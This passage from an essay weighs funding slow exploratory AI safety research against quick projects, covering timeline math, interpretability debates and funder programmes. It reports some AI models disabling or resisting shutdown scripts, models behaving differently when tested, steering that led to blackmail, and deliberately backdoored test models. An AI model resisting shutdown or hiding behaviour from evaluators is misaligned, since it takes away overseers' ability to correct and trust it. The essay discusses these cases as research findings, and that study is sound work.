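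Uncertainty about the deadline also helps slower projects. Suppose a funder thinks the median is equally likely to be two years or ten. The overall median is still about four years, but the chances of finishing in time become

nine-year project: (0.04 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.29

two-year project: (0.50 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.69

The multiple falls from 3.4 to 2.4. More than 90% of the slower project's value now comes from the chance that the deadline is far off, and a plan built around a single date would leave out that chance.

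Published forecasts are even more spread out than a constant yearly chance would imply. Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. With a constant yearly chance and a twelve-year median, the 80% range would be about 2 to 40 years. That model therefore gives less weight to the distant future, when slow research could become useful.

The benefit may also depend on the deadline. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a scenario is from how much good someone can do in it. If AI doesn't take over, its two estimates of the future's value are about 30% and 50% higher when AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than by 2027. If success is worth 40% more in the ten-year case, the multiple falls only from 2.4 to 2.2. The adjustment is also uncertain, since Forethought says its ranking could have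 been reversed if it had made the estimates on a different day.

Misjudging the deadline can make a spending plan less effective. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) modelled a funder who went from near certainty of medium timelines to near certainty of short ones and changed the spending plan to match. The new plan was 40% better than the old one. Correcting the opposite mistake improved the plan by 20%. The model concerns how fast to spend rather than which research to fund, but it suggests that overestimating the time left is worse than underestimating it.

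### Ord on early and late work

Exploratory work can also be useful by showing what to do next. This idea is central to Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Ord first gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People see distant problems poorly, so a researcher may spend a decade on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He therefore thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

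Other kinds of work are worth more if they are done early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner it happens, and training or recruitment has longer to produce results. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, so hiring more people at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was least sure of this last reason, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years. The histories of the five findings give it some support. For example, researchers learned how to test defences against adversarial examples over several rounds, and in each round they needed new defences to try to break.

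Ord concluded that early research on a specific risk was worth doing mainly for its side effects, such as showing which parts of the problem matter. Exploratory work on neural networks is valuable for much the same reason. But Ord assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, and recommended a decade of setting direction and building up resources before concentrating on specific research. That decade ended in 2024. With a closer deadline, nearsightedness about which research will help is a weaker reason to wait, and added resources have less time to produce results.

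The value of early information can be large if funders act on it. Suppose a nine-year project costs $1 million a year and has a one in five chance of success. If nobody can judge it before the end, it costs $9 million. If a result after the first year exposes three out of five projects as hopeless, the funder can stop those and continue the other two. The average cost is then

$1 million + 0.4 × $8 million = $4.2 million

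The same money can start about twice as many projects without losing any of the successes. At a four-year median, this would reduce the disadvantage from a multiple of 3.4 to about 1.6.

Real early results are less reliable. Saliency maps, which took little computation and looked convincing, would probably have impressed a reviewer in 2014. A reviewer in 2020 might have cancelled work on influence functions after the paper that called them fragile, three years before they became workable on large language models. Short projects also produce information sooner. A funder could run four two-year projects in a row in less than nine years and use the results of each to choose the next.

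### Cotton-Barratt and crowded fields

The formula treats B as fixed, but the hundredth project on a subject usually adds less than the first. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Under that assumption, going from 100 to 200 years of researchers' time helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one more year is inversely proportional to the total.

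He used this to compare work for a world in which AI arrives within two decades with work for one in which it arrives in the five decades after that:

early value / late value = (P₁ / P₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the early and late scenarios. P is the probability of each, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total effort that people will put into it by the time it arrives. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave

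0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought early arrival much less likely than later arrival, but estimated that extra work on the early scenario would be about three times as valuable, because so few people would have had time to contribute.

The result depends heavily on the last number, which individual estimates put between 1.4 and 30. With the other medians unchanged, that range gives results from 0.5 to 10. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work attracts more work and each field grows exponentially until someone needs its results. This model uses the amount of work each field has had so far instead of the total future effort. The late problem had received about three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, making late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

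These estimates date from 2015. His early period ran to about 2035, so a two-year project and a nine-year project started today would both finish within it. If arrival by 2035 is now more than a third as likely as arrival in the following fifty years, and the other estimate still holds, the second model also favours early scenarios, which strengthens the case for projects that finish soon.

Diminishing returns can also favour exploratory work if other funders neglect it. Suppose quick and slow projects are equally promising apart from the deadline, and returns in each group follow Cotton-Barratt's logarithm. The next dollar then adds value in proportion to S(L) divided by the money already in the group. The best split equalises the value of the next dollar across the two groups, so each group's funding is proportional to its S(L). If the median time to the deadline is four years, 23% of the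 money should go to the nine-year projects. That share rises to 38% with a ten-year median and falls below 1% with a one-year median.

This changes the question from whether to fund exploratory work to how much. If slow projects already receive more than their share, the next dollar should go to quick ones, however good the slow ones are. The percentages also depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions. For example, if there are only a few good exploratory ideas, returns will fall faster and the best share for exploratory work will be smaller.

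Funders also have to choose when to spend, because money they keep can earn interest while a deadline approaches. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice and tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. A near deadline can therefore justify a larger budget as well as a different mix of projects, and a larger budget might give exploratory work more money even if its share falls.

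### Projects that don't finish

A project that misses the deadline is worth nothing in the formula, which is too harsh if its early results are useful on their own. Suppose a nine-year project delivers 30% of its benefit after three years and the rest at the end. With a four-year median deadline, it keeps

0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.33

of its full value, instead of 0.21, and the multiple falls from 3.4 to 2.2. Research on adversarial examples produced something like this. By 2018 it had taught people to distrust a defence that had survived only standard attacks, seven years before Anthropic's classifiers went into service.

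*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished work may also give AI researchers something to continue. If a nine-year project has no value until it is complete and the median deadline is 2.7 years, the formula gives it a tenth of its usual value, which matches one reader's guess. The loss would be smaller with a longer median or useful early results. But quick projects can also leave useful partial results, so counting them doesn't always favour the slower project.

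## What do researchers and funders propose?

Most proposals for funding exploratory work differ on how long researchers should follow their curiosity before testing a result, and on who should pay for the rest of the work. Interpretability researchers have publicly argued about the first question since 1 December 2025, when a leading team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, trying the simplest methods first, and checking progress on something measurable.

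### Two weeks, then a test

The team starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can measure that yet, so the team chooses a proxy task it can measure on today's models. For this goal, the task could be to take a current model that behaves differently when tested and remove the difference.

Projects driven by curiosity can start without a proxy task, but the researchers set a time limit in advance. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. It then looks for a task to test what it has found, or at least a prediction that could turn out wrong. If it finds neither, Google DeepMind recommends dropping the project or extending it once for another fixed period. Slow experiments can have a longer limit.

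Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, ran a project of this kind. They compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason step by step, and measured how much their predictions of each next token differed. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The ordinary model could also backtrack fairly well when given the word "Wait", so they suspected that it had the skill but not the ability to choose when to use it. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

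The team proposes the time limit mainly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged them largely by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a few directions. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the method became useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided this did not justify how much the field was investing in them.

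A second reason is that advanced AI may arrive soon. Google DeepMind considers arrival in two to five years likely enough that it particularly values work that pays off by then. But it would take much the same approach if advanced AI were 20 years away, because it thinks research progresses faster when it is tested regularly.

A third reason is that current models already misbehave in interesting ways, and simple methods can often explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the same instruction.

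The two-week rule would probably not have stopped any of the five findings, because each first paper contained a measurable result. For instance, a network misclassified altered digits, and a steering vector changed how a sentence ended. But saliency maps would also have passed, because they could locate objects in photographs. The rule can remove projects that never produce a testable result, but passing it doesn't show whether a result will lead to a dependable tool. A stricter rule requiring a safety task would have stopped work on probes in 2016.

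### Lindsey's freer approach

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five people at the time and worked with fewer rules. According to Google DeepMind, the team picks an interesting question and tries things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

The steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. A numerical target could have spoiled the experiment. Searching for the vector that caused the most misbehaviour would have told the researchers little about how the model normally behaves. Aiming only to stop the model from mentioning tests would not have been enough either, because several vectors did that without leading to blackmail.

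Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually noticed that the direction in which the model's activations varied most seemed to represent its assistant character. This finally gave them something to test, such as whether keeping the activations high along that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one extension might have ended the project too early.

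Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models and private training data, where there is a lot left to discover. It doesn't expect most researchers to have the same advantages. Lindsey's team has since moved closer to the pragmatic position by focusing more on work that could affect safety within 18 months.

### Newton, Darwin and the critics

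In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that planning for impact steers people away from important science. He thought it nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs would be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also worried that a ten-year limit would create a sense of scarcity that discourages the kind of thinking that leads to such breakthroughs.

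Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know beforehand whether a safety method will work. He thought most other safety research was of uncertain value and possibly harmful.

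Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funder because they were chosen for having succeeded. They show that a breakthrough doesn't require a plan for impact, but a funder needs to know how often and how soon undirected work produces breakthroughs. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team wants some researchers to continue this work but suspects that too many already do it because they enjoy it. It gives no count to support that suspicion.

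In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues that pragmatic interpretability is a poor way to get practical results. Researchers who study activations do extra work but are judged on the same measure as people who prompt or retrain the model. If projects continue only because they score well on that measure, the ones that survive may teach nobody how models work. Yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure. His example is natural language autoencoders. Their descriptions can include things that the activations don't contain, and the descriptions can't be traced to particular parts of the activations.

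Such descriptions helped Anthropic trace a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data, although he is right that they don't explain the mechanism. Working with activations also doesn't always add cost. Google put probes into Gemini largely because they cost far less than having a language model read everything.

### The 18-month argument

Some alignment researchers think the date of powerful AI should hardly affect what they study. In one online discussion, this argument rested on an estimate that building, testing and deploying the best available idea would take about 18 months at any given time. The argument was that researchers should therefore look for better ideas until the danger is about 18 months away, then deploy the best one they have. Someone choosing a project today would do the same thing whether the danger was 10 years away or 100.

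The estimate is plausible for methods that already work. Probes reached Gemini about a year after companies wanted a cheaper way to check conversations, and steering took a few months at most to reach an audit. The estimate doesn't fit influence functions, which still have no public use on a real system.

One objector argued that people who expect the danger soon should try to shorten the 18 months, for example by paying engineers to put the best current idea into products. That might waste money if the danger is far off. The objector added that many ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them, so advice to "develop better ideas" doesn't settle which ones to develop. The person who made the original argument agreed that timelines would matter somewhat more if deployment took five years.

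The argument also has an exception for a real chance that the danger arrives within 18 months, which its author thought most forecasters ruled out. With a constant yearly chance and a median of M years, the chance of arrival within 18 months is

1 − 2^(−1.5/M)

This is 4% if the median is 24 years, 10% if it is ten years and 23% if it is four years. A funder who expects a four-year median should therefore already be paying for deployment as well as new ideas.

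### What the large funders support

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. It marked eight areas as favourites. One of these was practical uses of interpretability, included because there were few cases where interpretability had beaten simpler methods. It set a high bar for funding in three areas: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

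The areas closest to exploratory research were probably toy models, the search for features in activations, the theory of why models generalise as they do, and the study of models' stable preferences. Open Philanthropy neither listed these as favourites nor held them to its high bar. It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful, but saw reasons to fund some anyway: dangerous AI might arrive slowly, society might delay it, or AI assistants might finish the research, as Nesov also argues.

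The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more willing to fund theory. It chose research areas for its Alignment Project because it thought the safety community underrated them. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded about one in thirteen, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One of the first 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Another went to economists who study how rules and incentives could help control AI.

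In February 2026, the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put total support at £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to the first 60 projects. It also promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

No funder appears to publish what share of its money goes to exploratory work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That is about 7% of the $168 million the funder reports for technical safety, security and field-building that year. The two figures use different categories, and the $12 million probably includes applied work.

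Far more money was available by late 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the $168 million grew to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Its technical safety team alone granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams plan for a range of dates. The figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled in mid-2026, add up to about $1.8 billion in expected grants that year from all the funders it covers. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some of the money may be counted twice.

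Coefficient Giving also funded theory, making its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. That is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned for all 21 areas in early 2025. Resolution acknowledges that existing nonprofits working on alignment theory have not yet changed how companies build their strongest models. It hopes to do better within a few years by having AI do much of the research and checking the results separately with proofs and experiments.

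Grants are still much shorter than the nine years that probes took:

| Grant | Length | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project, first round | 4 to 6 months | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Open Philanthropy, single project | 6 months to 2 years | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | 2 years | Over $70 million |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI | 3 years | $68 million |

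The UK grant length comes from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. Funders can renew a short grant so that the research continues, as Coefficient Giving did for Epoch AI. But a researcher who needs results to show in the next application has a reason to avoid questions that take a long time to answer.

### Ways to pay for the work

A funder can use several kinds of payment, and each deals with a different cause of delay.

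| Design | Cause of delay it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small staged grants | Nobody knows which early ideas deserve more money | Reviews take time, and early results can mislead |
| Prizes | Researchers lack a clear target or a reason to meet it | Entrants may improve the score without solving the problem |
| Access to frontier models | Outsiders can't test their methods on the strongest systems | Companies worry about security and secrecy |
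| Paying for tool-building | Few people do the engineering between a paper and a product | It can't rescue a method that doesn't work |

Small grants can be quick. Manifund, an online platform where independent people choose many of the recipients, made 234 grants for about $6 million in 2025 with one full-time employee, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The average grant was about $26,000, enough for an early test of an idea, but spending $1 billion would take some 39,000 grants of that size. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, says that a shortage of people to find and check projects already holds back most of the money.

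The funding conditions at each stage also matter. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the fund pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. This protects public money but suits engineering better than exploration, because researchers who are exploring may not know their next milestone. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a looser arrangement, with $108 million guaranteed and $52 million dependent on hiring and computing needs. Neither condition requires a particular finding, so the researchers can change direction without losing the money.

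Prizes are rarer. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to the SafeBench competition and to a UK AISI bounty scheme for new evaluations. A prize could help with a defined problem, such as reducing the compute needed to run influence functions, but entrants have to pay for their own attempts. A team that spends $1 million for a one in five chance of winning needs a prize of $5 million to break even on average. Prizes for safety methods also need a delay before payment so that others can try to break the winning method. Without such a delay, judges might have rewarded many of the image defences that failed soon after publication.

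Money alone can't solve the problem of access, because outsiders usually can't read the activations of a company's strongest models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights. These models are useful for developing a method, but the strongest models are private and may behave differently. Resolution expects that companies may require strong security before they share such models, and sees this as one advantage of a large organisation, which can spread the cost of security over many projects.

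Paying people to turn old findings into tools shortens the engineering stage. More people helped put probes into Gemini than wrote the paper about them, and outsiders could not simply reuse the earlier software for running probes alongside a model. Grants for shared software, datasets and tests on real traffic would help the next developer. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, could support such work, among other things. For probes, however, better engineering could have saved at most about one of the nine years.

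None of these four designs does much to shorten the wait for a problem to appear. Researchers can shorten it by deliberately training a model to have the problem, as Hua and colleagues did when they built a model that behaved differently when it was being tested. Google DeepMind values such models because they let people study a future problem now, with a known right answer, but warns that they are artificial enough to produce quirks that don't carry over to real systems. Open Philanthropy's favourite areas in 2025 included a version of this approach, in which researchers hide a backdoor in a model and check whether standard safety methods can find or remove it.
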